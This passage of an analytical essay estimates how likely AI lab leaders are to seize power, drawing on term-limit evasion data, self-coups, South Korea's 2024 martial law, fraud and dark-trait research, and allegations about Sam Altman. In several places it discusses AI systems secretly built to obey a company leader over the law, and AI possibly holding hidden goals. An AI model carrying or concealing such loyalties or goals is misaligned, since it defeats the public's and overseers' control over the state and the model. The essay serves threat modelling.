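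The class has almost no cases of an unprecedented technology. The atomic monopoly is the clearest, and a rate estimated from one case with no attempts depends more on the statistical assumptions than on the case. The people who controlled the bomb were also public servants under command. When the Joint Chiefs thought the country might need to strike first, they sent the question to Truman, and when Anderson campaigned publicly for a first strike, he lost his job. A lab leader with final say over his company has no commander who can dismiss him. The government could still restrain him, but only if it found out in time and its own forces did not depend on his systems.

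## Office-holders who could become autocrats

People who fear a power grab sometimes compare lab leaders with aspiring autocrats, meaning politicians who set out to rule without limits. That class can't supply a base rate for attempts, because it includes only politicians who made one. Alberto Fujimori belongs to it because he sent troops to shut Peru's congress in 1992, while Peruvian presidents who left congress alone do not. The rate of attempts in the class is therefore 100% by definition, however common or rare they are among politicians in general. Statisticians call this mistake selecting on the outcome.

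Arguments from resemblance often count the autocrats who had a trait but leave out the other leaders who had it. Suppose that all 20 autocrats in a history book claimed that only they could save their country, and that another 380 leaders made the same claim but left office on time. Then only 5% of the leaders who made the claim became autocrats, though a lab leader who made it might seem alarming to someone who had read only the book.

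It is better to define the reference class by something that comes before the act. A forecaster can start with leaders who had the chance to seize or keep power, then count how many took it. The count can still be biased if the forecaster decides that a leader had a real chance only because he tried. Presidential term limits avoid this problem because the constitution sets the date when a president must leave. Every president who reaches that date enters the class, including those who leave without resisting.

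### Presidents at the end of their terms

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at almost every country that had presidential term limits at any time after 2000. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term ran out before August 2018. Somebody tried to get round the limit on 60 of them, or 26%, though the essay rounds this up to about a third. In six of those cases the attempt was meant to help a past or future president. Óscar Arias of Costa Rica, for example, had already left office when he asked the supreme court to strike down the limit so that he could run again. Without those six, sitting presidents tried to stay in office on 54 of the 234 occasions, or 23%. Allowing for chance variation alone, the true rate could be roughly 18% to 29%.

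None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. They used its own procedures, with the following results.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president expected to control | 6 | 2 |
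| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. Among presidents who sought amendments, all 16 who proposed abolishing term limits succeeded, but only 4 of the 15 who asked for just one extra term did. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that asking for less caused the failures. They think presidents who were unsure of their power made smaller requests.

Most of the failed attempts met widespread popular resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso burned the parliament building. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba abandoned his amendment the day before it was due in parliament because he realised he might lose. Courts did much less to stop presidents. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to succeed, when it prevented President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. When Niger's court tried, the president dissolved it. Courts helped the president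 in 30% of the successful attempts.

### Why this is a rate given opportunity

Each of these presidents already ran a government and had to choose, by a known date, between leaving and finding a way to stay. The count also includes cases where the president did not try to stay. It therefore comes much closer than any figure for executives, founders or military officers to measuring how often people try to keep power when they have the opportunity.

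The opportunities were far from equal, however. Versteeg and colleagues say that about half of the presidents outside the strongest democracies tried to stay in office. If so, nearly all the attempts came from about half of the occasions, and presidents in the strongest democracies almost never tried. They may have had less desire to stay, or they may have known they would fail.

Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay on but didn't try because he knew he would never succeed. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably don't count this as an attempt. But this puts Rawlings in the same category as a president who wanted to retire, and the two might behave very differently if they had an army of obedient machines. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a statistical study of coups, likewise finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether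 anyone attempts one. The 23% could therefore understate the share of presidents who would have stayed if nobody could have stopped them.

Other features of the count raise the figure. Presidents who reach the end of their last term have survived elections, rivals and sometimes plots, so they are probably more powerful than the average head of government, and years in power may have changed them. The count also includes some attempts that few people would call power grabs. Before his failed bid for a third term, for example, Uribe won a second after Colombia's congress passed an amendment allowing it, the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment, and voters re-elected him. If a third of the 54 attempts were similarly legitimate, the rate for power grabs would be about 15% instead of 23%.

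### Counting self-coups

The term-limit figures miss self-coups in the middle of a term, such as when a president unlawfully closes the legislature or the courts. An estimated 148 self-coup attempts took place between 1946 and the start of 2021, 110 of them in autocracies and 38 in democracies.

These numbers are easier to turn into a rate per person than the numbers for military coups, because a country usually has only one head of government. If the world had an average of 50 democracies over those 75 years, that would be 3,750 years of government. Thirty-eight attempts would then be about 1% a year, or 5% over five years in office. The average of 50 is an assumption. The yearly rate would be about 1.3% with an average of 40, or 0.7% with 70.

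The 5% is compatible with the much higher 23% for presidents at their term limits. A president in the last year of a final term has to choose between obeying the rules and keeping power, and leaders don't face that choice in most years. Closing a legislature is also a more drastic act than asking it for an amendment.

*The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed* (Jancuk 2026) reports that self-coups succeed more often than conventional coups. Attempts to evade term limits also have a higher success rate, at two-thirds compared with about half for military coups. A leader in office already appoints the ministers and commands the army, and so has less to take over.

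Researchers disagree about which events belong on the list, partly because some leaders remove checks on their power so gradually that no single act looks like a coup. Tom Davidson told Filan that Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and that most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, but that it is hard to say when the coup happened. A count of sudden self-coups will miss cases like this, so the rate of 1% a year is probably too low for unlawful concentrations of power as a whole.

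### Martial law in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, claiming that the opposition parties contained "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. Regan, Seo and Bae (2026) report in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* that soldiers landed at the National Assembly by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber, while citizens, lawmakers and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances. Lawmakers forced their way in and voted unanimously against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it within six hours.

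The attempt needed many people's help. Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, took responsibility for ordering the troops to act, and police helped to seal off the assembly. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) reports that the justice minister, Park Sung-jae, had the official in charge of travel bans called in to work and told the head of the prison service to check prison capacity. An appeals court found that both instructions played a key part in an insurrection. But when the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the assembly's quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

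Yoon's criminal cases are still going on. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* explains that the court treated a declaration of martial law as an insurrection only if it involved using force to stop a constitutional body from functioning. The court concluded that Yoon had sent troops to paralyse the assembly. The judge also cited his attempts to have political opponents arrested, including the leader of his own party.

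Yoon has appealed, arguing that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection and that he meant to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

One of Yoon's convictions is final. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that in July the court upheld a seven-year sentence for offenses including denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation, and using his security service to resist arrest. In another case, the Seoul High Court found in December 2026 that he had sent drones over North Korea to help create a pretext for martial law, but it cut his sentence from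 30 years to 23. Yoon says the flights were a response to North Korean provocations, and his lawyer plans to appeal again, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*.

South Korea is a rich country that had held free elections since the late 1980s, so the case shows that a leader of such a country can try to seize power, but not how often this happens. Yoon was the eighth president elected under the 1987 constitution, and one attempt by eight presidents is 12.5%, with a 95% range from below 1% to just over 50%. South Korea was also selected on the outcome, because nobody would have picked it for this calculation if Yoon had served out his term.

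A crowd at the doors of the National Assembly, hesitant troops and determined lawmakers defeated Yoon's attempt at martial law within hours. His failure is therefore weak evidence that a leader whose machines could seal the building before lawmakers arrived would also fail.

### Are heads of state the likelier usurpers?

Some people think the record suggests that fears about lab leaders would be better directed at political office-holders. Davidson told Filan that established democracies resist military coups well but have recently been much worse at resisting takeovers by their own leaders. A head of state begins with legitimacy. Officials will generally carry out his orders unless they see a reason to refuse, but neither they nor soldiers have a duty to obey the head of an AI company.

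Davidson thinks AI would strengthen heads of state in two ways. A government that controlled powerful AI and denied it to its opponents would have a large advantage in the long manoeuvring that usually precedes a takeover by a head of state. Leaders also now have to give their human supporters a plausible justification for each step, which limits how brazen they can be, and a leader who relied on AI instead would not face that limit.

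The presidency gave Hugo Chávez a hold on power that he had failed to get by force. As a lieutenant colonel, he led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and went to prison. He won the presidency in 1998, brought in a new constitution the next year, and in 2009 won a referendum that abolished term limits. His supporters point out that voters approved these changes.

One reply is that a president doesn't build AI systems and would have to get them from a company. If the company's leader had secretly made the systems loyal to himself, the president's legal authority would do little to protect him, because the systems guarding him would obey the company's leader instead. A president's methods are also easier to see. Versteeg and colleagues explain that a constitutional amendment gives opponents something to mobilise against, and Yoon announced his own attempt on television. If a lab leader hid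 a loyalty in his systems, the public might not know there was anything to protest until it was too late.

Even if presidents are more dangerous than lab leaders, lab leaders may still be dangerous. Each lab leader might be much less likely than a president to take a real chance to become an autocrat, but several might have such a chance at the same time, which raises the probability that at least one would try. A president and a lab leader might also cooperate, combining the president's authority with the lab leader's technology.

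The argument is strongest where a government keeps close control of the most capable systems and can check what they are loyal to, and much weaker where officials have to rely on a company's assurances about how its systems will behave.

### How presidents compare with lab leaders on the five tests

Presidents do better than the other classes on opportunity and counting. Every president at a term limit had at least some chance to stay, and Versteeg and colleagues could list nearly all of them. They had to judge whether to count proposals that never became formal, but this affected few cases. They counted such a proposal only if the president had taken concrete steps and the proposal had caused unrest.

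The act matches less well. A self-coup is a power grab by definition, whereas an attempt to evade a term limit can range from a popular reform to the end of a democracy. Presidents also already control the state and try to keep or extend that control, but a lab leader would have to acquire it and could not do so by proposing a constitutional amendment.

Presidents probably have a stronger incentive than lab leaders to try to seize power. A president who does nothing at the end of his term loses his office and often his protection from prosecution, while a lab leader who does nothing keeps his company and his fortune. This difference would shrink if the lab leader expected a rival to overtake him or a government to take over his company, because he too would then have limited time to act.

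The restraints on presidents and lab leaders are harder to compare. A president faces a legislature, courts, an organised opposition and journalists who watch for autocratic conduct. The formal checks on a lab leader may be weaker, since no constitution limits how long he can run his company and some founders have great influence over their boards. But those checks apply to his control of the company. To control a state, he would still have to overcome its defences, without the legal authority that makes officials inclined to obey a president.

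Selection also suggests a lower rate for lab leaders. Politicians spend years seeking public office, and presidents who want to stay can claim that the public wants them to. When Paul Kagame of Rwanda announced that he would seek another term after 2017, he said he was accepting the people's request, and 98% of voters had backed the necessary amendment in a referendum. Most lab leaders have never run for office and cannot claim a mandate from voters. However, someone who wanted power and expected AI to provide it might well start an AI company instead of going into politics.

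The 23% figure is probably too high for a lab leader whose opportunity resembled an ordinary president's, with a public that could resist and officials who could refuse. It could be too low for a leader who expected no resistance, because some of the presidents who left on time may have done so for the same reason as Rawlings.

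## Whether breaking rules for money predicts seizing power

Researchers know much more about how often business leaders lie to investors than about how often they try to take over a state. The fraud figures can help forecast a power grab only if there is transfer, meaning that people who break rules for money are also more likely to seize power when they get the chance. Without transfer, proof that a lab leader had cheated investors would not be evidence that he was more likely to seize power.

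### Two views of character

A chief executive who has deceived investors for two years has shown that he can lie to people who trust him, keep lying when they ask questions, and let strangers bear the losses. Anyone planning to take over a government with AI would need the same capacities, because he would have to deceive his board, his engineers and any officials who inspected his systems. People who think fraud strongly predicts seizing power believe that dishonesty and the wish to dominate usually go together and change little with age. They see fraud as an early sign that someone would do something worse if he had the opportunity.

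Sceptics think corporate fraud and seizing power have little in common except that both are illegal. Executives who falsify accounts are often hiding a loss or trying to meet a target, so they are protecting a position they already hold, whereas someone who seizes power risks their current position to gain a new one. The penalties also differ. Dyck and colleagues note that all the alleged frauds they counted ended in settlements, because executives lose their insurance cover if a court convicts them, while the leader of a failed coup can be imprisoned for life or executed. Coups have also required armed supporters until now, whereas a fraud may need only a compliant finance chief.

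The acts also feel different to the person committing them. An executive who inflates this quarter's sales can tell himself that next quarter's will make up the difference and that nobody will be hurt. It is much harder to overthrow a government without noticing that the act is momentous. Some people who seized power cared little about money. Maximilien Robespierre, whose admirers called him the Incorruptible, backed the purge of elected deputies from France's National Convention in 1793 and helped to direct the Terror.

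### Infidelity, traffic offences and fraud

The best evidence for transfer comes from studies of whether bad conduct in one part of life predicts bad conduct in another. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used records from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people seeking affairs. Hackers published the site's customer data in 2015, including records of about a million paying users in the United States. The researchers matched names and billing addresses in the data to people with a record of professional misconduct and to similar people without one. For instance, they compared each Chicago police officer who had a misconduct record with a colleague of similar age and experience in the same district.

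| People with alleged or proven misconduct | Paying users among them | Paying users in the comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% | 2.2 |
| 1,319 financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% | 2.4 |
| 613 people whom the SEC sued, compared with financial advisers | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8 |
| 569 people whom the SEC sued, compared with chief executives and finance chiefs | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.2 |

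The last column gives likelihood ratios, which are how many times more likely the evidence is if a person did the thing in question than if he did not. Paying for the site was roughly twice as common among people who had committed professional misconduct as among those who had not, so learning that an adviser had paid should roughly double the odds that he had committed misconduct.

Griffin and colleagues also looked at large public companies. In an average year, 5.6% of the companies faced a shareholder lawsuit or had to restate their accounts. The figure was 5.6 percentage points higher, or roughly double, where the chief executive or finance chief had paid for the site. Use of the site by other senior executives made no difference. The researchers take this as a sign that the top two people matter more than the company's culture, though other executives may have less influence over the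 accounts. Griffin and colleagues cannot fully rule out that companies already inclined to misconduct hire such leaders.

Traffic and criminal records give a similar result. In *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Robert Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) checked executives' records for offences such as drunk driving, domestic violence, disturbing the peace and speeding. In a preliminary 2011 draft, they compared 110 companies that the SEC had accused of fraudulent accounting with 110 similar companies. When the fraud began, 20% of the chief executives at the accused companies had a record, compared with 5% at the others. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, but only about 28 chief executives in the sample had a record, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.

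A second comparison in the draft is more persuasive because it holds the company constant. Among 75 of the accused companies, the SEC was more likely to name the chief executive or finance chief as a perpetrator if that person had a record. Chief executives with records were not linked to more fraud by other insiders or to more honest mistakes in the accounts, though one would expect both if they had simply run sloppy companies. But the SEC catches only some frauds, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC's methods could have affected the results.

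Both studies support some transfer from one kind of misconduct to another, and suggest that it weakens as the two become less alike. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research in which financial advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as others to commit misconduct again, while paying for an infidelity site only about doubled the odds. An executive who has committed fraud is therefore a serious risk to future investors. Seizing a state is much less similar to fraud, so the ratio is probably closer to two than to five, and possibly below two.

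None of these researchers measured attempts to seize power, though, and politicians with commercial misconduct in their past have differed in how they responded to losing power. Italian courts convicted Silvio Berlusconi of tax fraud over film rights for his television company, though he denied the fraud. As prime minister, he left office after narrowly losing the 2006 election, and again in 2011 after losing his majority. Donald Trump agreed in 2016 to pay $25 million to settle claims that Trump University had defrauded its students, without admitting wrongdoing, and four years later he tried to overturn his election defeat. He says he was contesting a fraudulent election, but courts rejected that claim. Prosecutors charged him over the attempt and dropped the case after he won in 2024. Yoon Suk Yeol had made his name prosecuting corruption before he sent soldiers to South Korea's parliament.

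A researcher could get better evidence than anecdotes by checking the past business conduct of the presidents Versteeg and colleagues studied, who were reaching the end of their terms. These presidents tried to stay in power on 54 occasions and did not on 180. If the president had a record of commercial misconduct on 16 of the 54 occasions and 27 of the 180, the likelihood ratio would be about 2, with a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 3.4. That would rule out both no link and a very strong link between commercial misconduct and trying to stay in power. The records would be a problem, though, because a president who stays in power can suppress investigations into his past, while one who leaves may face charges that his successor invented.

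### Dark traits

Psychologists have a possible explanation for why different kinds of bad conduct cluster in the same people. People who score high on one of the four most studied "dark" traits tend to score high on the others. These traits are Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness) and sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering).

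Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018) that dark personality traits share a common factor, D. They defined D as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or provoking harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. Across four studies with more than 2,500 people, they found that D accounted for much of what the traits had in common and predicted selfish and dishonest behaviour, including in tasks with real money. If D contributes to both fraud and power grabs, then committing fraud is evidence of high D and indirectly of a willingness to seize power.

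Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, apply this idea to political leaders and to people who might control advanced AI. They argue that dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, and that Machiavellian and narcissistic people are often obsessed with gaining power. Such people may therefore be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. But their best-known examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and a list of dictators with dark traits omits everyone who had the same traits and never sought power. They also say some of the evidence linking malevolent leaders to worse outcomes for society is fairly weak.

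Dark traits predict actual lying only weakly. In *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad*, Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen (2024) gave 751 volunteers a personality questionnaire and then 20 number puzzles. Good performers had a chance of winning €10. Seven puzzles had no solution, so the 74 people who claimed to have solved more than 13 were probably lying. They scored higher on all four dark traits, but the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.16, and the scores overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate liars from honest people.

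Extreme scores were more informative. Very high psychopathy scores were about six times as common among the liars as among the others. But the percentages imply that only about ten people had such scores and that about four of them lied. That is a rate of about 40%, compared with 10% overall, so most people with very high scores were still honest in the test. With so few people, a slightly different sample could also have given a very different ratio.

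Even among students, the traits predict some kinds of dishonesty better than others. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a review, describes a study in which Machiavellianism was strongly associated with cheating among men (a standardised coefficient of 0.65) but only weakly with plagiarism (0.19). Falsifying accounts and overthrowing a government have much less in common than cheating in an exam and copying an essay, so a trait that predicts fraud may not predict seizing power.

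The traits that get people into trouble also differ from those a usurper would need. Robert Davidson and his colleagues interpret an executive's offences partly as a symptom of poor self-control. Installing a hidden loyalty in AI systems and concealing it until the right moment would take a great deal of self-control. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* argues that callous, manipulative people who can control their impulses are probably more dangerous than those who are also impulsive, because they avoid convictions and diagnoses and may present themselves as selfless. If so, reckless driving could be a fairly good predictor of clumsy fraud but a very poor predictor of a patient coup.

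### Why one dishonest act predicts the next so poorly

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. They tested the children in classrooms, at home, at parties and in athletic contests, often without the children realising that anyone could check. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported that a child who cheated in one setting was often honest in another, and that the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.23. If half of the children cheated on each of two tests, that correlation would mean that 62% of those who cheated on the first also cheated on the second, compared with 38% of those who were honest on the first.

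Psychologists have often cited this as evidence that honesty depends mainly on the situation. But the average correlation of 0.23 between single tests is well above zero, and later researchers who reanalysed the data found a modest general tendency towards honesty. Averaging several tests removes some of the noise in each. At that correlation, a child's average over ten tests should correlate at about 0.75 with the average over ten others. Griffin and colleagues likewise found that the excess use of the infidelity site was greatest among police officers with the most complaints against them.

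Averaging improves predictions of a person's general conduct much more than predictions of any one act. The same ten-test average would correlate at only about 0.42 with a single further test. A long pattern of deceit towards many kinds of people is much better evidence about a lab leader than one episode. But a power grab is a single, very unusual act, so even that pattern would leave a lot of doubt about what he would do with an army of obedient machines.

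### The limit that common misconduct sets

Because would-be usurpers are rare, most people who commit a common kind of misconduct are not among them, however strongly a willingness to break rules for money carries over to seizing power. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chief executives would seize power if they could, a prior of 2%, and 100 have committed fraud. Even if all 20 are among the 100, a randomly chosen fraudster has only a 20% chance of being a would-be usurper. If 410 of the 1,000 have misreported their accounts, the chance for one of them is at most 20 in 410, or 4.9%.

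The same limit applies to the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(misconduct, if he would seize power) / P(misconduct, if he would not)

The top of the fraction can't exceed 1. If would-be usurpers are rare, nearly everyone belongs to the group that would not seize power, so the bottom is close to the prevalence of the misconduct in the whole population. The ratio therefore can't be much more than one divided by the prevalence. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of companies misreport their accounts in a given year, which gives a limit of about 2.4. Their estimate for securities fraud is 10%, which gives a limit of about 10.

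A forecaster updates a prior by converting it to odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratio and converting back. A prior of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, so a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability to 3.9%, and a ratio of 5 raises it to 9.3%. The cross-domain studies make 2 a reasonable guess for commercial fraud. A ratio of 5 seems too high, because fraud would have to predict a power grab about as well as an adviser's past misconduct predicts further misconduct.

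These limits also depend on the period covered. Different companies commit fraud in different years, so up to about 47% might do so at least once in a decade, by the rough calculation made earlier for large firms. If the only evidence is that a leader's company committed fraud at some point in the past ten years, the limit falls from 10 to about 2.1. Even that limit is for companies, some of whose chief executives had nothing to do with the fraud.

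A forecaster usually knows only about misconduct that somebody has discovered, which is rarer than misconduct in general. Shareholder lawsuits eventually caught about 3.4% of large companies in an average year. If a third of frauds are discovered, whoever commits them, then at most a third of would-be usurpers can have a known fraud on their record, and the likelihood ratio for a known fraud is still at most about 10. It could reach 29 only if every would-be usurper had been caught. The limit would be lower if the most dangerous people are also the best at hiding what they do.

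For the same reason, a clean record is only weak evidence that a leader won't try to seize power. If 20% of would-be usurpers have committed fraud, compared with 10% of everyone else, then 80% of would-be usurpers and 90% of everyone else have not. Learning that a leader has never committed fraud therefore lowers a 2% prior to only about 1.8%.

Rarer conduct can be much more informative. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring dark traits, estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of people. Clear evidence of a trait that rare could in principle have a likelihood ratio of up to 50, though nobody can reliably diagnose an executive from interviews and news reports. The limit could be higher for conduct closer to seizing power. If only one executive in a thousand would secretly instruct his engineers to make an AI system obey him over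 the law, discovering such an instruction could raise the odds of a power grab far more than another case of misleading investors could.

### Whether larger stakes change behaviour

If control of AI could decide who governs a country or the world, those stakes might change what people are willing to do. Experiments on honesty offer a little evidence. In *Incentives and Cheating* (2017), Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy offered prizes of between $1 and $50. Some participants reported the result of a die roll and could worry that somebody might learn the true number. Others thought of a number, rolled a die and said whether the two matched, so nobody could prove they had lied. Larger prizes made little difference to lying in the first group but increased it in the second.

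If this carries over to much larger stakes, concealment matters more than temptation alone. An executive who expects auditors to find a secret loyalty may resist even a very large prize, while one who is certain that auditors can't find it may be more likely to give in as the prize grows.

In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues found that people became more honest as the stakes rose. Research assistants handed more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to employees at places like banks, hotels and museums in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet had no money and 51% of the time when it had about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tested wallets with about $94, the rate reached 72%. The most likely explanation is that keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it has more money in it, and people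 don't want to think of themselves as thieves.

Other experiments are inconclusive. In *The Truth About Lies* (2019), Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig combined 565 experiments involving about 44,000 participants. They found that the size of the reward affected dishonesty, but different kinds of experiment sometimes led to different conclusions. They also saw signs that journals had favoured striking results.

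The sums in these experiments are too small to extrapolate to control of a state. A fortune of $100 billion is about a billion times the money in the fullest wallets, and continuing the wallet trend that far would falsely imply that nobody ever steals a fortune. The participants were also ordinary people making a small decision in a few minutes, while a lab leader would have months to plan and find justifications. The experiments are useful mainly as evidence that a bigger prize doesn't always make people behave worse.

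Power may matter more than money. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how much they and their followers would earn. A leader could increase his own pay by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders chose such options more often when they had more followers and more ways to divide the money. In the second, with 240 people, leaders made repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from being corrupted by power.

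The sums were again small, and taking extra money from a group in a laboratory experiment is legal. Still, the result suggests that a record of honesty from before someone had power could be a less reliable guide to their conduct afterwards. This applies to lab leaders, most of whom built their reputations when their companies were far less powerful.

Very high stakes could also make past dishonesty a weaker predictor of seizing power, while making all leaders much more likely to try. Suppose that in an ordinary crisis 1% of honest leaders and 5% of dishonest ones would try to seize power. If the prospect of a rival controlling the world raised those figures to 40% and 60%, dishonest leaders would be only one and a half times as likely as honest ones to try, rather than five times.

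### Seizing power to stop a rival

A leader who has never cheated anyone might still seize power because he thinks somebody worse is about to. This motive is plausible in the AI industry, since emails from 2017 show that OpenAI's founders worried Demis Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, though their worry is not evidence that he would.

A simple calculation shows how this reasoning could lead a well-meaning person to act. Let the leader give a value of 1 to a future in which nobody seizes power, 0 to a rival's dictatorship and v to his own rule. If he thinks a rival will otherwise seize power with probability r, waiting is worth 1 − r to him. He prefers a successful power grab of his own whenever

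v > 1 − r

To justify seizing power himself, a leader who thinks his own rule would be half as good as freedom has to believe that the rival is more likely than not to succeed, while one who thinks it would be 90% as good has to believe only that the rival has a little over a 10% chance. The danger depends on how highly he rates himself and how much he fears the rival, and people tend to be biased about both. Two rivals who reason this way can also frighten each other into acting, because each one's preparations confirm the other's fears.

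The calculation leaves out the lawful alternatives. A leader who fears a rival can warn the government, publish evidence or support inspections of every company, including his own. A power grab would look like the lesser evil only if he thought all of these were hopeless. Truman faced a comparable choice when he expected Stalin to acquire the atomic bomb, and he rejected a preventive war. But he answered to voters and could not have won easily.

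People who seize power to prevent something worse do not reliably give it back. The Brazilian officers who overthrew President João Goulart in 1964 said they were saving the country from communism, and the armed forces then ruled for 21 years. A sincere wish to save the world does not rule out dark traits either. *What is malevolence?* argues that such traits are compatible with real moral convictions, and that some narcissists believe that they alone can save the world.

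This motive makes commercial misconduct weaker evidence that a leader would seize power. If half of would-be usurpers are people of principle who commit fraud no more often than anyone else, and the other half commit it five times as often, the likelihood ratio for fraud is 3, the average of 1 and 5. Evidence of fraud then raises a 2% prior to 5.8%, instead of the 9.3% it would reach if all would-be usurpers committed fraud five times as often. Evidence about the principled half would have to come from elsewhere, such as how a leader talks about his rivals and whether he accepts limits that would also bind him.

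### Fear of prison, exposure and disloyal AI

A dishonest leader who mainly wants money has good reasons not to attempt a coup, since he is already rich and could lose his fortune and his freedom if it failed. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Punishment for fraud is far from certain, since ordinary scrutiny seems to catch only about a third of cases. An executive might therefore readily commit fraud but be too cautious to attack a government that would certainly respond.

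However, that caution depends on the chance of failure. Someone who succeeds in seizing power may control the courts that could still punish a successful fraudster. An executive who thinks a coup has a 90% chance of succeeding sees only a 10% risk of prison, even if failure would mean a certain life sentence. Prison is therefore a strong deterrent while the state can defend itself, but becomes a weak one if AI has made a coup look safe.

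Fear of prison could push a dishonest leader towards a power grab. A leader who expects prosecutors to uncover an old fraud has something to gain from controlling the government that employs them. Fraud would then predict a power grab because it created a motive, even if dishonesty and ambition were unrelated traits. This would apply only to leaders in serious legal danger, so it would not justify treating every fine or settlement as a warning.

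The risk of exposure deters a plotter only while he needs help from people who could report him. If a lab leader is known to have deceived people before, his engineers might be more suspicious of him, making it harder to install a secret loyalty in an AI model. That safeguard would not work if AI systems did the engineering.

As Filan argued, the possibility that the AI has hidden goals of its own ought to deter a careful leader. But Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people take more risks and would be more likely to ignore warning signs when developing advanced AI. The people whose past conduct is most worrying may therefore be the least deterred by fear of a disloyal AI.

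## Adjusting for the record of the actual leaders

A forecaster can start from the rate in a reference class and then adjust it for what each lab leader has said and done. Each statement or action changes the estimate by its likelihood ratio, so it matters only if would-be usurpers are more or less likely than other members of the class to have said or done it. Most founders want control of the company they start, so if the class is founders, the forecaster should count a leader's desire for control only to the extent that it is stronger than a typical founder's.

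Much of the damaging material about lab leaders consists of allegations, which are weaker evidence than proven conduct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of would-be usurpers have misled their boards, compared with 20% of other executives. Suppose also that colleagues accuse 60% of the executives who misled a board and 20% of those who did not, because quarrels and misunderstandings produce accusations too. Then 36% of would-be usurpers and 28% of the others face an accusation. Proof that a leader misled the board has a likelihood ratio of 2, and would raise the probability that the leader is a would-be usurper from 2% to 3.9%. An accusation alone has a ratio of about 1.3, and would raise it to 2.6%.

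The record is also very uneven, because lawsuits and leaks have exposed far more about Sam Altman and Elon Musk than about the others. Former colleagues of Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Liang Wenfeng have not testified about the three men's honesty in any comparable trial, so the shortage of complaints about them is only slightly reassuring.

### Altman's candour

Misleading a board is the lowest rung on the ladder of conduct. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and director. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Much of the company threatened to quit, and he returned within a week. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed him, lost their seats.

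The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances. OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

Several senior colleagues had doubts about Sam Altman. The journalist Karen Hao reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work (cited in Fortune, 2025). Hao also reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020, had described his tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The Amodeis now run a rival company, which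 gives them a motive to criticise him, though their criticism may still be true.

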